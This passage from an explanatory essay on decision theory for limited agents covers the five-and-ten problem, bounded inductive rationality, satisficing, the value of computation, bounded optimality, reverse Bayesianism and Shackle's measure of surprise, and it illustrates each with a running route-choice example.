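2. The agent will find it if the search is long enough. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the $5.
3. It will then get $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It won't take the $10. In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true. The agent can prove this much by examining its own code.
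6. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P. So there is a proof of P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The logic is valid. P is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10. "If it takes $10, it gets $10" is true for the same reason, and so is "if it takes $10, it gets $1 million". Once the agent's choice is settled, every such statement about the option it rejects is true, so these statements can't help it compare the options.

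Using probabilities doesn't avoid the difficulty. The probability of getting $10, given that the agent takes the $10, is the probability of both events divided by the probability of taking the $10. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, this is 0/0, which is undefined. Experience doesn't correct the error either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what would happen.

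We could change the program to look for any proof of what both options pay, then take the option that pays more according to that proof. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the proof that gives the actual payoffs is very short. But in a more complicated world with the same payoffs, that proof gets longer while the misleading one hardly does, so the program may find the misleading one first.

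Another suggestion is that a real agent is never certain of its choice, since its hardware might fail. This makes the probabilities defined but not sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because it would be malfunctioning. If it avoids going right for this reason, it learns nothing about the path on the right.

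A programmer could instead make the agent occasionally take each option at random, so that it learns that taking the $10 pays $10. However, an unpredictable act can have different results from the same act done as a policy. Suppose an interviewer who can read the agent's code is hiring a security guard. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft, so stealing would seem profitable to the agent. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that stole as a policy.

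People take the $10 without difficulty. They may think they would have to be blind to take the $5, but they still see that taking it would be worse. McCarthy's greedy John has no difficulty either, because McCarthy gives him a rule for working out the result of every action, including those he won't take. An agent inside its world must work out such a rule itself, and Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody yet knows how to define it in general. Ordinary accounts of "what would happen if" don't cover this case, because the agent must consider an act that its own code makes logically impossible.

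### Contradictions from logical omniscience

A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code also knows what it will do, because its choice follows from the code and the situation. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) argue that this can produce a contradiction. In their example, Option 0 pays 1/2. Option 1 pays 1 if the agent's program chooses Option 0 in this same situation, and nothing otherwise.

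If the agent knows that it will choose Option 0, it knows that Option 1 is worth 1, so it chooses Option 1. If it knows that it will choose Option 1, it knows that Option 1 is worth nothing, so it chooses Option 0. Either way, its choice contradicts what it knew. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that an agent that knows every logical truth and chooses without randomising cannot follow the standard theory here.

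The agent should take Option 0, because it would get nothing if it took Option 1. But an agent that knows it will take Option 0 gives Option 1 a probability of zero, so its expected reward for Option 1 is again 0/0. Oesterheld and colleagues admit that the example is artificial, but they use it because games between agents that predict each other have the same structure.

Logical omniscience also makes the standard theory useless for many ordinary problems. Suppose one option pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6. Under the theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which probably no computer could do. Most people would take the 0.6, because they can't predict the digit any better than by tossing a coin.

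*Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, compares four ways to model an agent that doesn't know all the consequences of what it knows. The first lists what the agent knows. The second requires the agent to be aware of a statement before it can know it. The third gives the agent an algorithm that answers "yes", "no" or "?" to each question. The fourth lets the agent consider impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic fail. For the digit of π, the algorithm would return "?", while an agent of the fourth kind would consider both a world in which the digit is 0 and one in which it is 1, although at least one of these is impossible. All four models represent what the agent doesn't know, but none includes a rule for choosing.

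### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and colleagues offer a standard of rationality for agents that face one decision after another and learn from the rewards. Each time, the agent chooses an option and estimates what it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and "promises" a reward. The agent is rational, in their sense, if it meets two conditions:

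- *No overestimation.* In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good evidence for rejecting it. It gets this evidence by following the hypothesis on some occasions and adding up the rewards minus the promises. If it rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, this total must fall without limit.

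The agent judges an option only by what happens when it takes that option, so the definition doesn't include what an untaken option would have yielded. This avoids the difficulty in the five-and-ten problem.

In the contradictory example, one hypothesis always recommends Option 0 and promises a reward of 1/2. Option 0 always gives that reward, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is at least 1/2, and because the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 1/2. Option 1 gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take Option 0 almost every time. Another hypothesis may recommend Option 1 and promise a reward of 1. Each test lowers that hypothesis's total by 1, so the agent can keep rejecting it as long as the tests continue, however rarely.

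Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one. At each decision, the hypotheses bid against each other, and the highest bidder chooses the option. It pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one with a bad record can eventually bid again. The total allowance paid out per decision shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time.

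This agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. A second theorem shows that in most decision problems no agent can meet the standard within the same time limit as its hypotheses, so the agent, like a predictor inside its own world, can't fully cover the class of computations it belongs to.

Three more theorems describe how these agents behave:

- If an option guarantees a certain reward, and the agent can efficiently identify the option and the amount, its average reward will eventually be at least that high.
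- If an option's rewards look random to an agent with its computing power, it learns to value that option at no less than the average reward. In repeated bets on digits of π, it therefore learns to refuse the digit when the alternative pays 0.6.
- If two such agents play a game, they can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone.

The last theorem means that these agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent tries to maximise only its current reward, so they don't cooperate from fear of punishment. They may also settle on other patterns, and the theorem doesn't determine which. In Newcomb's problem, they learn to take only the closed box, as evidential decision theory recommends.

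The main weakness of Oesterheld and colleagues' theory is that all its guarantees are about the long run. An agent can meet their standard and still choose badly the first million times, so the theory can't guide an agent that will bet on a digit of π only once. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality concerns the best program for a particular machine, but such programs are generally hard to find. Oesterheld and colleagues give up that aim for a standard they know how to meet. They think no theory could state the best use of ten hours of computing for every problem.

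## How an agent with limited time and computation should choose

A traveller who spends ten minutes working out which of two routes is five minutes faster arrives five minutes later than if they had taken the slower one immediately. An agent whose reasoning takes time, effort or energy has to decide how much to reason as well as what to do. Some theorists advise such agents to search only until they find an option that is good enough. Others weigh the benefits of thinking against the time, effort and energy it uses.

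### Options that are good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to the standard economic theory of choice because there was no evidence that people do, or could do, the calculations it requires in complex situations. He wanted a theory for agents with the knowledge and computing power that people actually have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality*, Simon introduced the term as shorthand for his criticism, and it now covers a wide range of theories about how limited agents do or should choose.

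In Simon's account, an agent has an *aspiration level*, the least it would find satisfactory. It examines its options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. Simon later called this *satisficing*. His example is someone selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable and has to answer each offer before seeing the next.

Suppose the owner gets one offer a day for four days and must accept the last one if they haven't sold by then. Each offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000. An owner with an aspiration level of $15,000 takes the first offer of $16,000 or $18,000. On average, this owner gets $16,750.

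An owner who knew the probabilities could do slightly better. Simon shows in an appendix that the best price to hold out for on any day is the average price the owner would get by waiting. The owner can find it by working backwards from the last day:

| Day | Average price from waiting | Offers to accept | Average price from this day on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Waiting is impossible | Any | $15,000 |
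| 3 | $15,000 | $16,000 or $18,000 | $16,000 |
| 2 | $16,000 | $18,000 (an offer of $16,000 ties with waiting) | $16,500 |
| 1 | $16,500 | $18,000 | $16,875 |

The difference between the two owners matters only when the first offer is $16,000, which the satisficer accepts and the other refuses. The calculation is therefore worth $125 on average. But Simon says it requires "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of later offers. Without that information, an owner can ask a high price at first, watch what people offer, and adjust. Simon suggests that aspiration levels generally rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. An owner who never adjusted and held out for $20,000 until the last day would get only $15,000 on average.

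Simon answers the objection that $25,000 is a better price than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory, by saying that a seller may never see the two offers together. When several offers arrive on the same day, the seller in his example takes the highest.

Simon also tried the idea on chess. Eight moves by each player can go in about 10²⁴ ways. He took two positions from the middle of a game and looked for a move that led to a clearly winning position, whatever the opponent did. In each, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. A player who searches like this needs to recognise a good move but doesn't need to show that it is the best. The method saves work only if the player can reach clearly won positions, which depends on the game and the player's skill.

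### Rational results and rational procedures

*From substantive to procedural rationality* (Simon, 1976) distinguishes two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is *substantively rational* if it is the right way to achieve the agent's goals in the circumstances. It is *procedurally rational* if it results from appropriate deliberation. For example, the prices and nutritional contents of foods determine which diet meets a person's needs most cheaply. The person could eat that diet by luck, or could plan carefully and still spend a few pence more than necessary.

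Simon thought economists had mostly studied rational results, while psychologists had mostly studied rational procedures. The difference is small when the best answer is obvious. If you offer someone a quarter or a dime, you can predict which they will take, but you won't learn much about how they think.

In harder problems, advice to choose the best option may be useless because finding that option would take too long. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10¹⁶ trips to choose from. A computer that checked a billion trips a second would need almost two years to check them all, and with 25 cities it would need almost 10 million years. Better methods can handle many more cities, but they also become too slow when the problem is large enough. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems should be about efficient ways to find good solutions.

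One way for an agent with limited time and computation to choose is to simplify the problem until it can find the best answer to the simplified version. When Simon and his colleagues helped factories plan production, they approximated a factory's costs with a quadratic formula because this made the best plan easy to compute. They hoped that plan would also be good for the real factory. Other planners keep more of the real detail and accept a satisfactory plan. Simon regarded both approaches as satisficing.

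### Putting the cost of thinking into the calculation

Bets on remote digits of π also troubled the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1967 he asked whether expected utility theory could allow for the time and effort of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox". I. J. Good suggested in 1971 that the theory could. He called ordinary expected utility maximisation *type I rationality*. An agent with *type II rationality* maximises expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of deliberation.

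Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a rule for choosing what to think about. As *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) explains, the rule uses the *value of computation*, which weighs the expected benefit of a computation against its cost. If the agent will act immediately afterwards, one can write it as:

VOC(c, b) = Σ_{b′} P(b′ | c) × max_a EU(a | b′) − max_a EU(a | b) − cost(c)

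Here b is what the agent believes now, b′ is what it might believe after computation c, and P(b′ | c) is the probability that c leads to those beliefs. The expected utility of the option that looks best now is max_a EU(a | b), and that of the option that would look best after c is max_a EU(a | b′). The agent performs the computation with the highest value. When no computation has a positive value, it stops thinking and takes the option that looks best.

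Suppose the traveller's memory contains a shipping timetable and the rules for opening the bridge. Together they determine whether the bridge is open to traffic today, but working out the answer takes 4 minutes. Without the answer, the traveller goes by Route A, which takes 30 minutes. With it, the trip averages 23 minutes, or 27 including the computation. The traveller should therefore do the computation, which saves 3 minutes on average. If the computation took 10 minutes, the average total would be 33 minutes, and the traveller should leave by Route A immediately. If it took 7 minutes, both choices would average 30 minutes.

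The rule can also favour a less accurate computation. Suppose a glance at the timetable takes 1 minute and gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the bridge is open or shut. If the traveller acts on that answer, its trips average 24.6 minutes. Including the glance, the total is 25.6 minutes, compared with 27 for the full computation and the trip. The traveller shouldn't do the full computation after glancing either, because it takes 4 minutes and would shorten the trip by an average of only 1.4 minutes if the glance suggests that the bridge is open, or 2.1 minutes if it suggests that the bridge is shut.

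But an agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too soon. Suppose the timetable is in code. Decoding it takes 2 minutes, and working out the answer takes another 2. The traveller learns nothing about the bridge from decoding alone, so the formula gives that step a value of −2, although the two steps together are worth 3. The full definition, in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), avoids this problem by assuming that the agent continues optimally after each computation. This value is generally too hard to compute, so researchers often use the one-step version as an approximation.

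*Learning to select computations* (2017) treats thinking itself as a sequential decision problem, in which the agent's beliefs are the situations and its computations are the moves. Each computation carries a penalty, and the agent may stop at any time without incurring another. A computation can be worth doing because of what it leads to.

### Judging the program

Russell and Subramanian think type II rationality is a step in the right direction but doubt that anyone can make it precise for a single decision. On their reading, a type II agent runs whichever deliberation leads to the best result for that decision. On a morning when the bridge is shut, the traveller does best not to deliberate, because it would take Route A anyway. But it can't know this without thinking first. Finding the best deliberation may be harder than solving the original problem. Good's method for chess was simple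 but far from the best.

This criticism is less damaging to Russell and Wefald's rule, which averages over a computation's possible results and so doesn't require the agent to know the answer beforehand. But estimating those averages also takes time, which the formula doesn't include.

Russell and Subramanian's alternative, *bounded optimality*, applies to the whole program:

l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, E)

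M is a machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is a set of environments with a probability for each. V is the average utility that a program l would achieve on M in those environments. The best program, l_opt, is the one in L_M with the highest V. If the utilities depend on when the agent acts, V already accounts for time spent thinking and needs no separate term for it. For example, a chess program that finds brilliant moves too slowly loses on time, and those losses lower its V.

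For the traveller, the three programs considered so far compare like this:

| Program | Average trip | Time spent thinking | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take Route A | 30 minutes | 0 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Follow the glance | 24.6 minutes | 1 minute | 25.6 minutes |
| Work out the answer | 23 minutes | 4 minutes | 27 minutes |

If the machine can run only these programs, it should follow the glance. On 3% of mornings, this sends the traveller to Route B when the bridge is shut, and the trip takes 61 minutes. Each of those choices turns out badly, but no other available program does better overall.

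Russell and Subramanian prove results like this for machines such as a mail sorter, which must read each address and send the letter to the right bin before the next letter arrives. The sorter has several procedures, each with a running time and an average quality. If each minute of running time reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the loss for its running time. If there is a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time.

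When the deadline is unknown, the order in which a machine runs its procedures matters. In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next 10 seconds, and the machine then uses the best answer it has. If it runs the procedures in that order, it gets the first answer after 2 seconds and the second after 7, so the average quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it runs only the best procedure, it has no answer for the first 7 seconds, so the average is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

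One reason to judge programs over many cases comes from mathematics. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, points out that the best output for a single yes-or-no question is the true answer. A program could print that answer without any reasoning. A program has to balance accuracy against computing time only when it must answer a whole set of questions.

By the same logic, a look-up table could be the best program for a machine with plenty of memory and few situations to deal with. Russell and Subramanian accept this because they judge an agent by what it does and don't require it to think. We therefore can't tell from an agent's bounded optimality whether it chooses in McCarthy's sense, which requires it to compare the consequences of its options.

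The standard is also easier to state than to meet. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits, which could hold any one of 2 to the power of 67 million programs. At least one must have the best average score in tournaments, but nobody knows which.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use similar ideas to explain human thinking, an approach they call *resource-rational analysis*. They start with a problem people have to solve, and make assumptions about which mental operations people can perform and how much time and effort these take. They then work out which procedure would make the best use of those operations, compare it with what people do, and revise the assumptions if the two don't match. If a commuter never checks the bridge, for example, the explanation might be that checking takes them more than 7 minutes.

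A researcher can make almost any behaviour look rational by assuming the right amount of time and effort for each step of a decision. The explanation is more convincing if someone can measure that time and effort separately or change it. If the commuter got an app that showed the state of the bridge in seconds and still never looked at it, the time and effort of checking would no longer explain their behaviour.

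### When thinking costs nothing

These theories make it possible to compare a limited agent with an ideal one by gradually lowering the cost of thinking. Suppose the traveller can either work out whether the bridge is open, which takes t minutes, or take Route A at once. Its average total time is the smaller of 23 + t and 30:

| Time to work out the answer | Best plan | Average total |
|---|---|---|
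| 10 minutes | Take Route A at once | 30 minutes |
| 7 minutes | Either | 30 minutes |
| 4 minutes | Work out the answer | 27 minutes |
| 1 minute | Work out the answer | 24 minutes |
| 0.1 minutes | Work out the answer | 23.1 minutes |
| 0 minutes | Work out the answer | 23 minutes |

As the time needed for computation approaches zero, the average approaches 23 minutes, the average for a traveller with conditional foreknowledge. The average does not improve suddenly when that time reaches zero, so a traveller that needs a tenth of a minute does almost as well as one that needs none.

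Several parts of the limited traveller's problem disappear along with the cost:

- *Search.* It no longer matters which option or computation the traveller examines first, because it can examine them all at no cost.
- *Stopping rules.* The traveller no longer needs to work out when to stop thinking, because thinking never costs more than it is worth.
- *Rules of thumb.* The glance saves no time and is less accurate than the full computation. It had already become pointless when the full computation took less than 2.6 minutes.

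A traveller that knows how long each route will take still has two routes open to it and prefers a short trip. It also has to compare 20 minutes with 30, or 60 with 30, because knowing the times isn't the same as preferring a route. The formula for the value of computation applies both to this traveller and to one with limited time and computation, with the cost set to zero for the first. This suggests that they differ in degree.

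Simon would probably object. He wrote that questions of computational efficiency don't arise for "an omniscient being", because it knows the consequences of any premises as soon as it has them. He accepted that one could formally turn satisficing back into optimising by counting the computation used as part of what is optimised. But he thought an important difference would remain, because a limited agent's main problem is to find a workable procedure. This problem may be small for an agent that needs little time or computation to reason, but it disappears only for an agent that needs none.

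Both views are compatible with the numbers. The two agents' results converge, even though the design of good procedures matters only to the bounded agent. That design also becomes less important as thinking takes less time. A traveller that can work out the answer in a tenth of a minute loses at most that much time by always working it out, so it has little need for a theory of when to think.

The traveller reaches 23 minutes only because its data already determine whether the bridge is open. If they didn't, instant reasoning would make it logically omniscient, but it would still take Route A every day and average 30 minutes. Faster reasoning also doesn't help with questions that no program can answer, such as what AIXI would do next, because no number of steps is enough.

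### Deciding how to decide

An agent too limited to find the best action is probably also too limited to find the best way of deciding. If it uses another method to choose its way of deciding, it must have chosen that method well too, and so on without end. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that theories of limited agents can survive this regress.

In Lipman's example, an agent can take $100 or a sum that depends on a complicated function, such as one that gives nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. It could guess, use a computer, or buy a book of algorithms. It may not know how long each method would take or whether it would work, so it may also want a way to choose between them.

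A little knowledge can sometimes shorten this deliberation. Only about one 500-digit number in 1,150 is prime. If the agent knows this and thinks that somebody picked the number at random, it expects almost $200 from the uncertain sum. Testing the number would be worth only about 9 cents, so the agent needn't spend long deciding how to test it. But an agent that doesn't know how rare primes are would still have to decide whether to look that up.

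Lipman's solution is a model that includes all these possibilities. The theorist starts with the agent's possible actions and describes how uncertain the agent is about them, then adds every procedure the agent could use to reduce that uncertainty. The agent may be uncertain about those procedures too, so the theorist adds procedures for choosing between them, and so on. The aim is to reach a *fixed point*, a set of options that another round would not expand.

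The finite levels generally aren't enough, because an agent could plan to use a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without limit, and no finite level would contain this plan. Lipman continues the construction past all the finite levels. He proves that it eventually reaches a fixed point if there is a limit to how much a single computation can reveal. The agent then takes whichever option looks best to it, and there is no higher level at which it could reconsider. It may be badly wrong about the options, but it would be strange for it to choose one that looks worse.

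The theorist goes through the levels when building the model, so the agent doesn't have to think forever. This answers the objection that a limited agent can't consistently be described as choosing the best procedure, since the procedure only has to be best in the agent's own view. But the proof shows only that a suitable model exists, not how to construct it, and it takes the agent's view of its options as given. Lipman adds that no procedure can remove the agent's uncertainty about the procedure itself, so some uncertainty always remains.

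The traveller must also limit the time it spends deciding whether to open the timetable. That time must be less than 3 minutes, because the computation saves a net average of only 3 minutes. If the traveller spent 5 minutes deciding and then did the work, the total would average 32 minutes, which is worse than taking Route A at once. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that for an agent that already reasons well, even perfect reasoning about its reasoning will often make things worse, because the agent reaches the same answer after more computation.

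In practice, then, agents have to start with something they haven't chosen by deliberating, such as a habit, a learned rule or a program somebody else wrote. Theories of how they should choose also take some reasoning for granted. MacFie admits that his theory assumes the person comparing methods of reasoning can analyse them without limit, and that doubts about that analysis would start a regress. Bounded optimality likewise leaves the designer to find the best program, so the agent avoids the regress but the designer could still face it.

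### Whether optimising asks too much

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that an agent needs to know more to optimise under constraints than to follow the classical theory. Both require it to know its options and how good they are, but an agent that accounts for the time and computation it uses in thinking also has to know how long each computation would take, how likely it is to change the agent's mind, and how much better the new choice would be. Gigerenzer thinks people instead use simple rules of thumb, which ignore most of the available information and work well in environments that suit them.

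Simon had made much the same point when he said that agents generally don't know how much time and effort it would take to discover more options. In his housing example, the satisficer needs only one number, whereas finding the best plan requires knowing the probability of every later offer.

A defender of bounded optimality can reply that the agent doesn't have to perform the calculation. A traveller whose program follows the glance never works out an average and may know nothing about probabilities. Its program is the best of the three whether or not anyone has proved it. The program may have arisen by trial and error, through evolution, practice or a programmer's work.

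This reply works if the theory is meant as a standard for judging agents, but not if it is meant to advise them. Gigerenzer could also accept the glance as a good rule of thumb and ask what the word "optimal" adds. Among other things, it lets us measure how good the rule is. We know that the satisficing homeowner loses only $125 on average because we calculated the best plan. Simon himself thought that determining which of two procedures is more rational usually requires a broader standard that covers both.

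Such a standard is only as reliable as the probabilities behind it. Suppose the homeowner makes the same plan as before, but each offer is actually equally likely to be $10,000, $12,000, $14,000 or $16,000. The owner rejects $16,000 on the first day because they expect to get more by waiting. They end up with about $14,310 on average, even if they accept $16,000 on the second day. The satisficer, still willing to sell for $15,000, gets about $14,730. The calculation gained the owner $125 when the probabilities were right, but here it costs them about $420. An agent with the complete table would have the right probabilities and avoid this mistake, but it would still have to pay for the calculation unless its reasoning was free.

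## Choosing when some possible futures have not been thought of

Suppose Route B has a ferry that the traveller has never heard of, and on some days it cuts the trip to 10 minutes. The traveller's table has no column for those days, but its probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 still add up to 1, so nothing in it looks wrong. Until the traveller thinks of the ferry, faster reasoning would only let it calculate the same 32-minute average sooner.

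### Small worlds and grand worlds

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, describes a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check, or throw it away. A cook who isn't sure whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette needs four states instead of two, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. Adding states in this way helps only a cook who has thought of the question, though Savage thought it works in general.

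Savage explained his approach with two proverbs. "Look before you leap" means planning in advance for every situation that could arise, while "you can cross that bridge when you come to it" means putting off later decisions until they arise. Savage's theory follows the first proverb, since it treats a whole plan as a single decision. Taken to the extreme, this would mean choosing a policy for the rest of one's life in every detail. He called that "utterly ridiculous" because it is far beyond human powers, as is planning even a picnic this way.

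Savage therefore applied the theory to *small worlds*, simplified problems, such as the one in the route table, in which people can consider the possibilities before acting. A *grand world* would include every distinction that might matter. One state of a small world covers many states of a larger one. For example, if only one of a dozen eggs is brown, "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 combinations of good and rotten among the other eleven. This small world omits detail but still covers every possibility, whereas the traveller's table omits the ferry altogether. Savage could give no complete rules for selecting small worlds and thought the choice might depend on judgment and experience.

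An ideal agent wouldn't have the human limits that make planning a whole life ridiculous, but another of Savage's worries might apply to it. He considered always using the entire history of the universe, "understood in any sense, however wide", as the world, and objected that this is vague. He suspected that nobody could make it precise without leaving something out.

The economist Ken Binmore argues that Savage's theory is valid only in small worlds. In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, Binmore (2007) calls a world large if it contains problems that one can't work through before they arise. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives the example of a manufacturer in a small world, who can safely claim that no other design for a can uses less tin. Its example of a large world is the one an aircraft manufacturer faces when designing a flight control system, because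 the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, justifies the restriction by how agents arrive at their probabilities. On his reading of Savage, people start with gut feelings. They imagine everything they might learn, ask what they would then believe, and adjust the answers until they are consistent. The usual rule for updating on new evidence applies only to the probabilities that result. Someone who hasn't imagined an event can't have prepared for it, and may reasonably rethink everything when it happens. Binmore cites the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as an example. He doesn't think more computing power would remove such surprises, and says nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider that speeds near that of light can't simply be added together.

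### Discovering a new possibility

Unlike an agent that is uncertain about the ferry, an agent that is *unaware* of it gives it no probability. Bayesian updating, the usual rule for learning from evidence, can't make the unaware agent consider the ferry, because it never adds possibilities. It only removes those that the evidence rules out and shares their probability among the rest in proportion.

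In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for adding possible futures that an agent had not thought of. Each state assigns one of the outcomes the agent knows about to each of its options. For a traveller with two routes and possible trip times of 20, 30 or 60 minutes, there are 3² = 9 conceivable states. The traveller believes that only two are possible, since Route A always takes 30 minutes and Route B takes 20 or 60. When it learns that trips can also take 10 minutes, the number of conceivable states rises to 4² = 16, and it now treats a third state as possible.

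Awareness can also grow when people discover a new option or a link between things they already know about. Scientists discovered a new option when they created the first artificial nuclear chain reaction. Doctors in Panama knew about yellow fever, but they once stood hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, unaware that the mosquitoes breeding in the bowls carried the disease.

Under reverse Bayesianism, the new state takes probability from the old ones in proportion, so the ratio between the old probabilities stays the same. For the traveller, that ratio is 7 to 3:

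| Probability of a 10-minute trip | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | Average for Route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not considered | 0.7 | 0.3 | 32 minutes |
| 0.05 | 0.665 | 0.285 | 30.9 minutes |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 29.8 minutes |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 27.6 minutes |

If the traveller later learned that the ferry had stopped running for good, Bayesian updating would restore the original 0.7 and 0.3.

The rule doesn't determine how likely the new outcome is, but the traveller should take Route B only if the probability of a 10-minute trip is above 1/11. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the probabilities an agent starts with either. That is fair, but an agent that keeps making discoveries has to decide how likely the new outcomes are each time.

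The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that the old ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter a friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you suspect an affair. Somebody then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair should now seem less likely relative to ordinary friendship than it did before, because friends might well plan a party.

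The ferry can cause the same problem. Suppose it runs only when the bridge is shut, on one day in ten overall. The probability of a 10-minute trip should then come entirely from the days when the bridge is shut. The probabilities are then 0.7 for a 20-minute trip, 0.2 for 60 minutes and 0.1 for 10 minutes. The ratio of the first two changes from 7:3 to 7:2, and Route B averages 27 minutes instead of 29.8.

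This example conflicts with an assumption Karni and Vierø use to derive their rule, which is that a discovery shouldn't change which of two options the agent prefers if both have the same results in the new states. One bet might pay $1 if Route B takes 20 minutes, and another $2.50 if it takes 60. Neither pays if Route B takes 10 minutes. Before the discovery, the bets are worth $0.70 and $0.75 on average, so the traveller prefers the second. Afterwards they are worth $0.70 and $0.50, so it prefers the first.

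A defender could reply that the traveller has learned both that there is a ferry and when it runs, and that reverse Bayesianism covers only the first. This protects the rule but makes it less useful, since people rarely discover a possibility without learning how it relates to others. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relaxed the theory so that a discovery can rule out old possibilities. For example, if the ferry ran whenever the bridge was shut, Route B would never take 60 minutes.

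Binmore instead gives new events a range of probabilities. He keeps the probabilities of the old events and uses them to set the limits of each range. If the ferry runs only when the bridge is shut, and the traveller knows nothing else about it, the probability of a 10-minute trip is between 0 and 0.3. Binmore suggests evaluating options with an average of the two limits. If the traveller uses the midpoint of 0.15 for both the 10-minute and the 60-minute trip, Route B averages 24.5 minutes. This method at least gives an answer, but the traveller has no evidence that the midpoint is right.

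### Shackle's measure of surprise

Shackle, who thought that choice requires uncertainty, wanted to replace probabilities altogether. He proposed that people judge an imagined outcome by its *potential surprise*, which is how surprised they now expect they would be if it happened. In *A critical reinterpretation of Shacklean decision theory*, Kwak explains a version that the economist Donald Katzner made mathematically precise. In this version, surprise ranges from 0 for a perfectly possible outcome, meaning one the person sees nothing to prevent, to 1 for a perfectly impossible outcome.

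Unlike probabilities, these surprise values don't have to add up to 1. Several rival outcomes can all have a surprise of 0, and the surprise of "rain or snow" is the lower of the values for rain and for snow. A person can therefore add an outcome without changing the values of the others, and can include a "residual hypothesis" that something not on the list will happen.

To choose, the person focuses on one possible gain and one possible loss for each option. These are the outcomes that attract the most attention because they are large, unsurprising or both. The theory doesn't fix how size and surprise combine. Suppose the traveller multiplies the minutes gained or lost, compared with Route A, by 1 minus the surprise:

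| Trip by Route B | Compared with Route A | Surprise | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Saves 20 minutes | 0.6 | 8 |
| 20 minutes | Saves 10 minutes | 0 | 10 |
| 60 minutes | Loses 30 minutes | 0.2 | 24 |

The traveller would ignore the ferry and judge Route B by the 20-minute and 60-minute trips, weighing the gain from the shorter trip against the loss from the longer one. People may weigh these differently.

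The theory suits someone starting an unusual business with no record of similar cases to learn from. It works less well when frequencies are known. If neither a 20-minute nor a 60-minute trip would be surprising, both get a 0, even if one is much more common. Earl (2023) also argues, in *Shackle's analysis of choice under uncertainty*, that the idea of several rival outcomes all being perfectly possible is flawed.

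Shackle's theory allows for an incomplete list but doesn't supply the missing possibilities. The ferry can't attract attention until the traveller imagines it, and the residual hypothesis doesn't specify whether the unknown outcome would be good or bad.

### Whether anyone could list every use

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that some possibilities can't be listed in advance at all. Their argument is about *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to an agent with goals. A screwdriver can tighten screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. The argument goes roughly as follows:

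1. The possible uses of an object depend on the goals, abilities and surroundings of whoever uses it. These keep changing, so the number of uses is indefinite.
2. One use can't be deduced from another. Knowing that an engine block can serve as a paperweight doesn't tell you that its corners can crack coconuts.
3. An algorithm can work only with the objects, properties and relations in its *ontology*, the set of categories it starts with, and with what follows from them.
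4. So an algorithm can't find a use that isn't already implicit in its ontology.
5. Living things do find such uses.
6. So no algorithm can do everything that living things can.

Different uses lead to different futures. If the argument succeeds, no algorithm could hold every possible future, however fast it ran.

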